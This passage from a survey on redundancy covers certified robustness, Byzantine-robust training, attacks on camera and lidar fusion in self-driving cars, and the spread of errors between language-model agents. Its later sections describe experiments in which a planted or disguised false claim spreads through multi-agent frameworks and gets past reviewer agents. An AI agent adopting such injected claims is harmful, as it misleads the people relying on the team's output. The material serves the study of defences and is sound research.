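The formula follows from how far the attacker can shift the cloud of noisy copies. A change of size d moves its centre by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by d/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by the same amount. In the example, both probabilities reach 50% when d/σ = 1.28, or d = 0.64.

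Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the designer has to estimate it from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p_A is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a distance of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies agree, the distance is 1.91, so a hundred times as much computation extends the guarantee by about 55%. In both cases, a small chance remains that the certificate is wrong.

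More noise increases the distance for given values of p_A and p_B, but it also hides details the model needs, which lowers p_A. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes with an ℓ2 size up to 0.5. A change of size 0.5 spread evenly over a typical ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels alters each colour value by about a third of one brightness step.

The proof treats the model as a black box, so the designer can replace it with an ensemble and keep the same formula. An ensemble helps if its members misclassify different noisy copies. Suppose there are two classes and three models, each right on 90% of noisy copies. If the models fail independently, a majority vote is right on 97.2% of copies, and the guaranteed distance grows from 0.64 to 0.96. If they all fail on the same copies, the distance stays at 0.64. In both cases, classifying each noisy copy takes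 three times as much computation.

### Byzantine workers in distributed training

Training a large model usually requires many machines, called *workers*. At each step, every worker computes a gradient from its own share of the data. A server averages these gradients and updates the weights. A single Byzantine worker can shift this average to any value. If nine workers send a gradient of 1 for some weight and the tenth sends −109, the average is −10.

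The median of these ten values is still 1. As long as fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, the median for each weight stays within the range of the sound workers' values. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, chooses one worker's whole gradient instead. If up to f of n workers may be Byzantine, Krum adds up the squared distances from each gradient to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the gradient with the smallest total. A gradient with −109 where the others have 1 would be far from all of them.

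Both rules stop extreme values, but sound workers' gradients differ somewhat because they see different data, and an attacker can hide within that variation. Baruch and colleagues showed in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) that a few workers making small, coordinated changes to many weights could defeat the existing defences and even take control of training. The attacker does not need to see the other workers' gradients.

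Distance is a poor warning sign because a malicious gradient can be closer to the sound gradients than they are to each other. Suppose sound gradients vary independently around their average, with standard deviation s in each of D weights. The squared distance between two of them is typically 2Ds². If a Byzantine worker sends the average plus 0.5s in every weight, the squared distance between that gradient and a sound one is typically only 1.25Ds², so Krum tends to choose the malicious gradient. A shift in the same direction at every step accumulates, whereas the sound workers' random variation largely cancels out over many steps.

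In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault reduce the normal variation in gradients by having each worker send a running average of its recent ones. Averaging ten independent gradients reduces their standard deviation by a factor of about 3.2, so an attacker must stay closer to the honest values to avoid detection. In the same year, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that if a rule limits attackers' influence only within each step, they can still derail training by coordinating over many steps. Their remedy combines running averages with a cap on how far each worker can move the result.

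These methods still rely on a trustworthy server. Without one, the workers exchange gradients directly, and a Byzantine worker can send different values to different recipients. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) addresses this setting, where the honest workers must also reach nearly the same result.

### Many items from one attacker, and certified mistakes

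All these defences limit the number or size of corrupted items, not the number of attackers. Ten poisoned records may come from ten people or from one person with ten accounts. Xiang and colleagues argue that a search engine will rarely let one attacker fill most of the top ten results, but this is a judgement about search engines that the proof does not support. A designer needs to estimate how many items an attacker controls to tell whether a certificate covering ten corrupted items is enough.

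As with Lipschitz certificates, a certified answer can be wrong. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes a method that raises an alarm if a patch changes a classifier's answer. Detecting the change is easier than recovering the right answer. In one ImageNet test, the method certified 72.7% of images, but only 70.1% were both certified and correctly classified, so about one certified answer in 28 was wrong before any attack.

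If nine of ten genuine retrieved web pages repeat the same mistake, RobustRAG will return it, and the vote margin will be too wide for an injected page with the right answer to change the result.

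## Redundant perception in vehicles, and rules that call for redundancy

Self-driving cars depend heavily on redundancy, mostly without such certificates. A car's *perception* software turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects, and its planning software acts on that list, so a missed pedestrian becomes a driving error. Many of these cars carry cameras, radar and *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, describes how the sensors differ. Cameras show colour and texture but do badly in low light. Lidar measures distance precisely, and radar works in fog and rain but gives a coarser picture. Sensors with different weaknesses seem less likely to fail together than language models trained on the same web pages.

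### Three ways to arrange the channels

Running several networks on the same sensor protects against a mistake that only one network makes, but not against glare on the lens, which affects them all. *Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (2021) recommends running different kinds of vision algorithm in parallel on the same cameras. It also warns that the redundancy disappears if one algorithm starts from another's output.

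Alternatively, one network can combine the data from all the sensors, which is called *early fusion*. The network can use faint evidence from several sensors at once, but it produces only one answer, so there is nothing to compare it with.

With fully separate channels, each sensor has its own network, and another program combines the results (*late fusion*). To compare a lidar detection with a camera detection, this program projects the lidar's three-dimensional box onto the camera image. If the projected box and the camera's box overlap by more than a set amount, the program treats the two detections as the same object.

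Some redundancy in cars protects only against broken hardware. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives the example of Tesla's driving computer, which has two AI chips and acts on their consensus.

### When the channels disagree

Suppose three channels each miss 1% of obstacles and report a false obstacle in 1% of empty scenes, independently of each other. The car's error rates then depend on how many channels must report an obstacle before it brakes.

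| Channels that must report an obstacle | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| one | 0.0001% | 3.0% |
| two | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| all three | 3.0% | 0.0001% |

Braking whenever any one of three sensors reports an obstacle almost eliminates missed obstacles, but a car that often brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. Requiring reports from two of the three reduces both missed obstacles and false braking compared with relying on one sensor. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (Julitz and Tordeux, 2022) analyses such two-out-of-three arrangements for camera, radar and lidar.

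When two channels disagree, neither has a majority. *Mitigating potential deviations*, guidance by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov published by the University of York, describes a converted golf cart that measured distances with lidar and a stereo camera. The cart relied on the lidar and used the camera as a check. This arrangement does worst when the lidar is wrong and the camera is right.

Unlike a railway signal, which can turn red when two programs disagree, a car at speed cannot simply switch itself off. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) explains that the car has to keep driving safely for some time after a component fails. Designers therefore give it a simpler plan to fall back on. In BMW's Personal Pilot L3, as described in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the car normally follows a plan based on all its sensors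 together, while each sensor channel separately checks whether the car is within a safety limit. If two or more of these checks fail, the car switches to a safe fallback trajectory.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes having several AI models vote, with a monitor to exclude any model whose results are inconsistent and a separate, non-AI perception path as the fallback. Monitors can also miss errors. *The Safety Shell* (2023) points out that a safety channel can catch a flaw in the main channel's perception of the road only if its own perception does not contain the same flaw at that moment.

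### Whether redundancy can shorten road testing

Independent channels would make it much easier to prove that a car is safe. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, calculated how much data proving this would take without redundancy. German traffic in 2019 had about one death per 250 million kilometres, and they assumed that people will expect machines to be at least ten times safer. Their most favourable estimate was 1.5 trillion labelled camera images without a fatal error. Labelling them at the minimum wage would cost about €1.2 trillion, or a third of Germany's annual economic output.

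Redundancy seems to reduce the testing needed, because to show that two independent channels fail together less than once in a trillion cases, a tester only has to show that each fails less than once in a million. In the favourable case, two independent channels would reduce the 1.5 trillion test images to 52 million, and three would reduce them to 1.5 million.

Even a slight correlation removes most of this saving. For two equally reliable channels that rarely fail, the formula for joint failure becomes approximately

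P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

where p is the failure rate of one channel and ρ the correlation between their failures. With p at one in a million and ρ = 0.01, the first term is 10,000 times as large as the second, so the pair fails about once in 100 million cases instead of once in a trillion. At that correlation, testing would still take about 37 billion images. To get the full benefit, ρ has to be about as small as p itself. Above about 0.4, testing two channels on separate sets of images takes more data than testing the whole system directly.

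Gottschalk and colleagues also found that proving such a low correlation takes about as much data as the original test. A tester who wants to use the shortcut therefore needs some other reason to believe the channels fail independently.

### How correlated vision models are

To see what correlations are realistic, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10 photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Using different architectures or different methods of setting the starting weights made almost no difference.

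They then added a penalty for making the same mistakes. A strong penalty lowered the correlation for letters to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. The pair was most accurate at a correlation of around 0.5, where it beat a pair trained without the penalty by less than one percentage point.

Showing each of five networks three-dimensional digits from a different angle was more effective, and the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. At that level, two channels would reduce the testing needed by a factor of four at most. Camera and lidar differ more than two views of a digit do, so their errors may be less correlated. These small networks were also wrong on roughly 10% to 35% of inputs, so they are a weak guide to the rare errors of a roadworthy system.

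### Machida's measures of coverage and certainty

Fumio Machida brought N-version programming to machine learning in a 2019 paper, *N-version machine learning models for safety critical systems*. The versions can be different models that receive the same input, or one model that receives different inputs. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) explains two measures from Machida's earlier work. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which at least one version is right, and *certainty* is the share on which all versions are right. The accuracy of a vote among the versions should lie between these two values.

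Nagao and Machida now count individual objects instead of whole images, because a detector that finds nine out of ten pedestrians is only partly wrong. They tested the new measures in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 2,000 images from each of five forward-facing cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. The last column of the table gives mean average precision, a standard object-detection score with a maximum of 1, for the case where at least half of the versions must report an object.

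| Versions | Coverage | Certainty | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| one model, one camera | 80.6% | 80.6% | 0.522 |
| three models, one camera | 93.2% | 70.0% | 0.560 |
| five models, one camera | 95.6% | 62.8% | 0.559 |
| one model, three cameras | 86.7% | 73.9% | 0.402 |
| one model, five cameras | 90.3% | 68.7% | 0.374 |

The best single model scored 0.588, higher than the vote of five models. A vote of four scored slightly higher than the best single model, at 0.609. Extra cameras raised coverage but lowered the detection score, partly because Nagao and Machida scored every camera against the objects in the central camera's view, and some of these objects appear shifted or hidden when seen from the side.

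Coverage can also overstate how much a version contributes. If one detector reports an object that isn't there and the others do not, this counts as an error that the others can correct, so a detector with many false detections can increase coverage. The pair of models with the highest coverage, 92.9%, had a detection score of at most 0.551, while one of the two models scored 0.570 alone.

The measures are more useful for spotting models that are too alike. Pairs from the YOLO family, a series of detectors, had coverage of only 84% to 85%. The tests included no attacks, so all these results concern ordinary errors.

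### Votes weighted by danger

Reading a 30 km/h sign as 80 is far more dangerous than confusing two warning signs, so *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) gave each possible mistake a penalty of 0, 1 or 10. The study totalled each model's penalties on half of the German traffic sign test set and gave more weight to models with lower totals. Three models then voted on the other half, about 6,300 images. EfficientNet, the best of the three, classified 98.1% of the images correctly and made 17 dangerous mistakes. Combining the models' weighted probabilities raised accuracy to 98.4% and reduced the dangerous mistakes to 11.

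Gao and colleagues then attacked the system with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value. A one-step attack did little damage. Under a ten-step attack, the weighted vote was right on 62.2% of images, compared with 46.9% for AlexNet, the weakest model and the paper's baseline. The other two models, attacked separately, scored 55.5% and 56.8%.

The vote probably helped less than these figures suggest. In a simpler version, each model names one sign, and EfficientNet's weight of 0.573 is enough to outvote the other two. That vote should always match EfficientNet's answer, and on unaltered images the results are identical. Under attack, however, the simpler vote scored 60.7% and EfficientNet alone scored 55.5%. The two tests probably used different attack images, with those used on the vote made to fool AlexNet, whose score is the same in both tests. If so, combining the three models' probabilities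 gained only about 1.5 points over EfficientNet on the same images.

The rule for ties also matters a lot. In the ordinary majority vote, Gao and colleagues used AlexNet's answer whenever all three models disagreed. Under the ten-step attack, this vote was about as accurate as the weighted ones but made 338 dangerous mistakes, compared with 48 for the weighted vote on probabilities. On ArTS, a set of Arabic traffic signs, the same weighted vote scored 93.1% under attack, and the best single model scored 92.1% in its separate test. Gao and colleagues do not report an attack designed to defeat the combined vote, the kind that broke earlier image ensembles.

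### Objects that several sensors miss

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that one object can mislead both sensors at once. Designers who rely on sensor fusion for security assume that an attacker cannot do this. With full knowledge of the perception models, the researchers searched for small dents and bumps that would make both detectors miss an ordinary object such as a traffic cone. They changed the object's shape because shape affects both the camera image and the laser reflections, whereas a sticker affects only the camera.

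In 100 recorded road scenes, both detectors missed the altered objects at least 91% of the time. Random changes of a similar size had this effect 8% of the time. In a driving simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs but stopped for an ordinary cone every time. No rule for combining the two detectors' outputs could have prevented these crashes, because neither detector reported an object.

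The physical evidence supports the same conclusion but is more limited. A real car's lidar missed a full-sized printed object in almost every frame, and both a camera and a lidar missed a small model of the cone in 18 of 20 positions. Cao and colleagues did not test a complete self-driving car on a road, or a network that itself fuses the sensor data. The best defence they tried, a filter that smooths the sensor data, still let 66% of attacks through, and they expected an adaptive attack to defeat it.

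They suggested that adding radar might make the attack harder, but *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes later work in which one type of object misled camera, lidar and radar. Attackers may not need the models' weights, since *Agent-OBJ* (2026) reports a method that designs such objects using only the detectors' confidence scores.

A fault or attack that affects one sensor can spoil the fused result. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the mildest attack on the camera lowered object detection performance by about 20%, although the radar was working normally. A large change in the camera data can dominate the combined data that the network uses. Fusion is also vulnerable to timing errors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites an attack called DejaVu, in which delaying the lidar by one frame reduced a three-dimensional detection score by 88.5%.

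Such failures can also happen by accident. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen frames and delays among the software faults that corrupt data before fusion, and recommends dedicated fault detection in addition to redundant sensors. Comparing the sensors can reveal many such faults. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies where camera and lidar detectors disagree, object by object. But a check for disagreement would miss the altered cone, because both channels show a clear road.

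Researchers have tested few defences for fused systems. Of the 48 attack studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only seven examined sensor fusion and 15 included real-world tests. Papers that expose a weakness in one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing it. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists a certified defence for models with several kinds of input, but the defence's designers tested it on video clips and food photographs, not on driving.

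### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may, but need not, achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans. The article is stricter about attacks, requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, with measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples where appropriate.

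These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by certain EU safety laws. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish standards, and that providers who follow them will be presumed to comply.

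Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to most cars. The Act lists the EU's vehicle approval laws in a separate part of its annex, and the European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

Carmakers work mainly with ISO standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers cases where everything works as designed but the car still misjudges the scene. Most neural network mistakes are of this kind. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both approaches to AI.

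Under ISO 26262, a manufacturer can divide a strict safety requirement between redundant channels and develop each channel less rigorously. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that part 9 of the standard allows this only if each channel can meet the original requirement by itself, not just as part of a vote. The standard also requires an analysis of dependent failures, meaning causes that could disable both channels. Engineers can do this by looking for shared parts, power supplies and software, without measuring how often the channels fail on the same inputs.

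Neither Article 15 nor these parts of ISO 26262 require anyone to measure error correlation. York's guidance comes closest. Bloomfield and colleagues write that "independence of failures should not be assumed" and that designers should consider correlation using experimental data "where possible". They recommend sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels, and different training data and model architectures. But the guidance is not binding and sets no limit on how correlated errors may be.

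## Errors passed between language-model agents

Unlike the sensors of a self-driving car, which observe the road separately, agents built on language models often read each other's messages, so one agent's error becomes part of another's input. For example, a planning agent may name the wrong version of a software library. A coding agent reads the plan and writes code for that version, and a testing agent mentions the version in its report. When the planning agent reads the report, the other two agents seem to have confirmed its claim, although neither has checked it.

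When agents copy a claim from one another, their agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose each agent is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If three agents reach the same answer independently, the odds that it is right are 729 to 1. If the second and third copied the first, the odds are 9 to 1, the same as for one agent. A reader who sees only the three statements cannot tell whether the agents copied. Extra agents that copy an error can therefore give it a majority instead of outvoting it.

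More capable models may be more prone to copying each other. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models reached almost complete consensus and corrected hardly any errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that other agents defer more readily to large models because large models write more persuasive explanations.

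### A threshold for the spread of a false claim

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of one false claim through a team of agents, much as epidemiologists model an infection. The model has three ingredients:

- β is the adoption probability, the chance that an agent takes up the claim after reading a colleague who relies on it.
- δ is the correction rate, the chance that an agent relying on the claim drops it in a given round.
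- A is the communication graph, a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 elsewhere.

Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i currently relies on the claim. In the next round it becomes

(1 − δ) · sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) · [1 − Π (1 − β · sⱼ)]

where the product runs over every agent j that agent i reads. The first term covers agents that keep the claim. The second covers agents that did not have it and take it up from at least one colleague.

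While few agents hold the claim, each round multiplies its spread by roughly 1 − δ + β · ρ(A). Here ρ(A) is the *spectral radius* of the graph, which measures how strongly the connections keep a claim in circulation. If every agent reads the same number of others, ρ is that number. The claim grows early on if

β · ρ(A) > δ

In a team of five agents that all read each other, ρ = 4. Xie and colleagues' measurements for such a team fit β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so β · ρ = 1.48, about 60 times δ. If one agent starts with the claim, the full formula predicts that an average of 49% of the team will hold it after one round, 78% after two and 92% after three. Better correction alone could not bring this team below the threshold, because δ is a probability and cannot reach 1.48. The agents would have to adopt claims less often or read fewer other agents.

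The threshold fails to predict the spread of errors in a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it. No claim can return to an agent that has passed it on, so ρ is zero and β · ρ can never exceed δ, yet the error reached 92% of the agents. The table shows three arrangements of five agents, measured over five rounds.

| Who reads whom | ρ | β | β · ρ | δ | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
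| everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 1.48 | 0.025 | 98% |
| a hub exchanges messages with four others | 2 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 0.000 | 100% |
| one-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.005 | 92% |

The formula indicates whether a claim keeps multiplying as it circulates. In a chain, a claim can reach the last agent without multiplying, as long as it is passed on at each of the four handovers. If each handover succeeds with probability 0.92, this happens 72% of the time on a single pass, and later rounds add further chances. A low ρ is therefore not evidence that a short workflow is safe. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a guarantee.

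These measurements used a random, meaningless codeword, and an agent counted as reached if its output repeated the codeword. They show how text travels through a team, but not how easily agents come to rely on a falsehood. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to runs with real false claims, the predicted share typically differed from the measured share by about 17 percentage points.

### One false statement in six frameworks

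Xie and colleagues next built teams of three or four agents with six popular software frameworks for organising agents. They gave the first or central agent a plausible but outdated statement about the project's data source. Every agent ended up relying on it in MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL, and an average of 89% did in LangChain. Some teams had a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but this did not stop the spread. A reviewer that reads only the other agents' work has no independent source to check such a statement against.

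How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In CrewAI and LangGraph, a manager or supervisor acts as a hub between the workers, so it can contain a worker's error but sends its own to everyone. An error that started at the hub reached 100% of the agents in both systems, while one that started with a worker reached 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. Both worker figures are below 25%, the share of one agent in a team of four, so in many runs even the worker that received the erroneous statement probably did not use it.

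Xie and colleagues also measured how much contaminated work had accumulated by the time someone intervened. It was 1.0 round when the correction came at step two, 2.9 rounds at step four and 3.9 rounds at step six. This amount would grow with time whether or not agents resist correction, so the figures only measure how much work might need redoing.

The near-total spread in five frameworks overstates how easily an ordinary mistake would be passed on, because the statement was part of an agent's standing instructions, which models are trained to follow. In a separate test, an attacker inserted one false claim as an ordinary message. The undisguised claim rarely reached the team's final product, although it did so in 47% of runs for one combination of framework and task. But two disguised versions reached the final product in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

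CrewAI and LangGraph are both built around a hub, but attacks on LangGraph nearly always worked. Details of routing and instructions evidently matter just as much as which agents talk to each other. In LangChain, a one-way chain with ρ = 0, the disguised claims reached the final product in 96% of runs.

### Tracking claims between agents

As a defence, Xie and colleagues built a layer that inspects every message before delivery and leaves the communication graph unchanged. It works as follows:

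1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of claims that the layer has already confirmed.
3. The layer releases claims that follow from the record. It blocks claims that contradict the record and sends them back to their author, with the conflicting evidence, for rewriting.
4. A claim that neither follows from the record nor contradicts it is uncertain. The fast setting passes it on with a warning, the balanced setting checks it if it comes from a hub, and the strict setting always checks it.

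The layer checks an uncertain claim by searching a knowledge base and using a language model to judge the evidence. The table gives averages over three frameworks, three kinds of task and three kinds of attack. Its first row shows a simpler defence, in which each agent reviews its own messages before sending them.

| Defence | Final product free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable product |
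|---|---|---|---|
| self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Blocking false claims was essential. When the layer only identified them, 3% of final products stayed clean, compared with 2% without any defence. Two competing defences, which checked whole messages or the routes between agents, kept the false claim out of more than three-quarters of final products. But they interrupted the work so often that only 11% and 16% of runs ended with a clean, usable product.

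The averages include the undisguised attack, which seldom worked even without the checks. The averages for the two disguised attacks alone are about 86%, 90% and 93%. The worst single result was 58%, for the fast setting in LangGraph. The checks relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and a company whose knowledge base lacks the relevant fact would have to leave more claims unresolved. The same language model splits the messages and judges the evidence, so one weakness could affect both stages, as with other stacked safeguards.

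The attackers knew which agents read which, but none adapted to the layer, since Xie and colleagues left adaptive attacks outside the scope of the study. An obvious target for an adaptive attacker is the uncertain category, which the fast setting lets through. The 89% was measured only against fixed attacks, and many image defences that had worked against fixed attacks failed once someone designed an attack for them.

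### When later agents correct the error

Agents do not always pass errors on. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten subjects, including DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each model received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split every answer into claims and gave the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on reference facts and a language model's judgement. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last.

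Jamshidi and colleagues tracked individual claims from one agent to the next. They found that 35% were errors that were corrected, 19% were errors that became milder, 21% were errors that survived unchanged, and 7% were errors that grew worse. The agents also deleted claims or introduced errors into correct ones in 15% of cases, which helps explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the hallucination score improved. A single model that looked up documents was more accurate than the chain, at 0.815.

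Part of the improvement may come from the order of the models. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5.3's average score is identical to that of the first agents in the three-model chains, and Llama-3-70B's is identical to that of the last agents. GPT-5.3 therefore seems always to have gone first and Llama last, so part of the fall from 0.42 to 0.27 may simply reflect the difference between the two models. In a smaller comparison that varied the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.33 and 0.34, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5.3 alone. Reading earlier drafts probably helped, but only about half as much as the headline result suggests.

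Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared the effect of giving an error to one agent with that of giving the same error to all agents. They tested three Qwen models on questions that require facts from several documents, organising the agents in six ways, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a mesh. A factual error at one agent lowered the accuracy of the final answer by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same error in the agents' shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points.

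A false passage in the shared input is a common-mode failure because it reaches every agent at once. Answering from each retrieved document separately therefore gives more protection than adding agents that all read the same documents. The damage also depended on how the agents were organised. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with feedback.

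These results probably differ from those of Xie and colleagues, where a single false statement spread to entire teams, because the other agents had more to check it against. A model that reads a mistake about photosynthesis can compare it with what it learned in training, and most of Yu and colleagues' agents still had the original documents when only one of them received the error. The agents in Xie and colleagues' study could not know from their training where a particular project kept its data. The studies also measured different outcomes, since an agent can repeat a false claim without the final answer being wrong. An additional agent seems to help mainly when it can check claims independently.

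Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error would spread without running the whole team. They changed each agent's input, measured how much its output changed, and combined the measurements along the paths that messages take:

total effect = I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ

The sum I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ measures how an error spreads between agents. W is a table of how much of one agent's error reaches each agent that reads its output. I represents the error where it first appears, Wᵏ gives the effect after k handovers, and L is the number of handovers in the longest path. Because the sum stops at the longest path, it also works for one-way chains. If each handover in a chain of five agents passes on 92% of an error, the sum gives 72% at the last agent, whereas the spectral radius of W is zero.

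The method's predicted ranking of which conditions would spread errors most correlated with the measured ranking at 0.84 on average, compared with 0.47 for a model fitted directly from the first input to the final output. Its predictions of effect size were only slightly better than the direct model's, but the ranking is still useful for deciding where to intervene. In a test with deliberately disabled agents, accuracy fell from about 32% to 17%, and repairing only the agent the method picked out restored it to about 31%.

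### Teams with and without a coordinator

A coordinator that checks the workers should help if a worker's error does less harm than the hub's. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving a single agent the same total computing budget as a team. They report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, agents that debated each other by 7.8 and agents under a coordinator by 4.4.

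These factors are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the records of each run. A factor of 17 therefore does not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes. The share of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3 compared with a single agent. On average, a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks and a team of independent agents on 63.0%, or 1.18 times as many. The amplification factor no longer helped to predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

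The independent agents also did not vote on an answer. A final step joined their outputs without comparing them, so the experiment does not show that independent agents with a majority vote spread errors. The table gives the change in success rate relative to a single agent.

| Task | Independent agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| web research | −35% | 0% |
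| office tasks | −11% | −1% |
| fixing software | −15% | −3% |
| command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| planning in Minecraft | −70% | −50% |

The coordinator did better than independent agents on five of the six tasks, but it clearly beat a single agent only in financial analysis, where workers could study filings, news and operations separately. In Minecraft, each action depends on the one before, so splitting up a three-step job used up the budget on messages without adding useful work. The models in these tests date from 2025, and the study found that teams gain less once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A coordinator may therefore add less as models get stronger, and Xie and colleagues' results suggest that it remains the worst place for an error to start.

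### Voting at every step

Voting can work much better if the agents vote often and cannot influence each other. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

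In MAKER, each call to the language model handles a single move. The model receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, and no call sees the other answers for the same move. It then discards the losing answers and uses the winning position as the input for the next move. Lyons and Vanderkulk limited the spread of errors in the same way, with frequent votes between computer modules.

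Suppose each call is right with probability p, the calls are independent, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins a vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of a flawless run is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. The table shows the result for p = 0.99.

| Required lead | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a flawless run |
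|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.011 | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely but adds only about one call per move, so raising the lead from three to four takes a third more calls. In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that erred on roughly one move in 1,000, and a lead of three was enough.

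The steps have to be tiny for two reasons. First, a longer step is less likely to be right. At 99% accuracy per move, a block of 100 moves is entirely correct in 37% of attempts, and a block of 1,000 in about four attempts out of 100,000, so the system would need an enormous number of calls before correct blocks began to match. Second, the system can only count votes if it can tell which answers agree. This is easy when two agents name the same disk and peg, but two business plans or legal opinions almost never match word for word, and a model that judges whether they agree can make mistakes.

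MAKER's voting also depends on mistakes being uncorrelated. Suppose the model is right only 40% of the time on one move. If an answer must lead by three votes to win, the vote picks the right answer 23% of the time, and if it must lead by four, only 16%. One such move among a million would probably ruin the run, and requiring a larger lead would make failure more likely. Language models often share mistakes, and all of MAKER's votes come from the same model.

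Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and no move went wrong in both runs. The model made about one error per 1,000 moves, or about ten per run, so the check rules out frequent repeats but not occasional ones, which did occur in the full run. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves, but this happened considerably more often when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers. One move needed 18 rounds of voting.

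MAKER discards any answer that is malformed or longer than 750 tokens, on the theory that the model has become confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding malformed answers instead of repairing them reduced the number of moves on which both votes were wrong.

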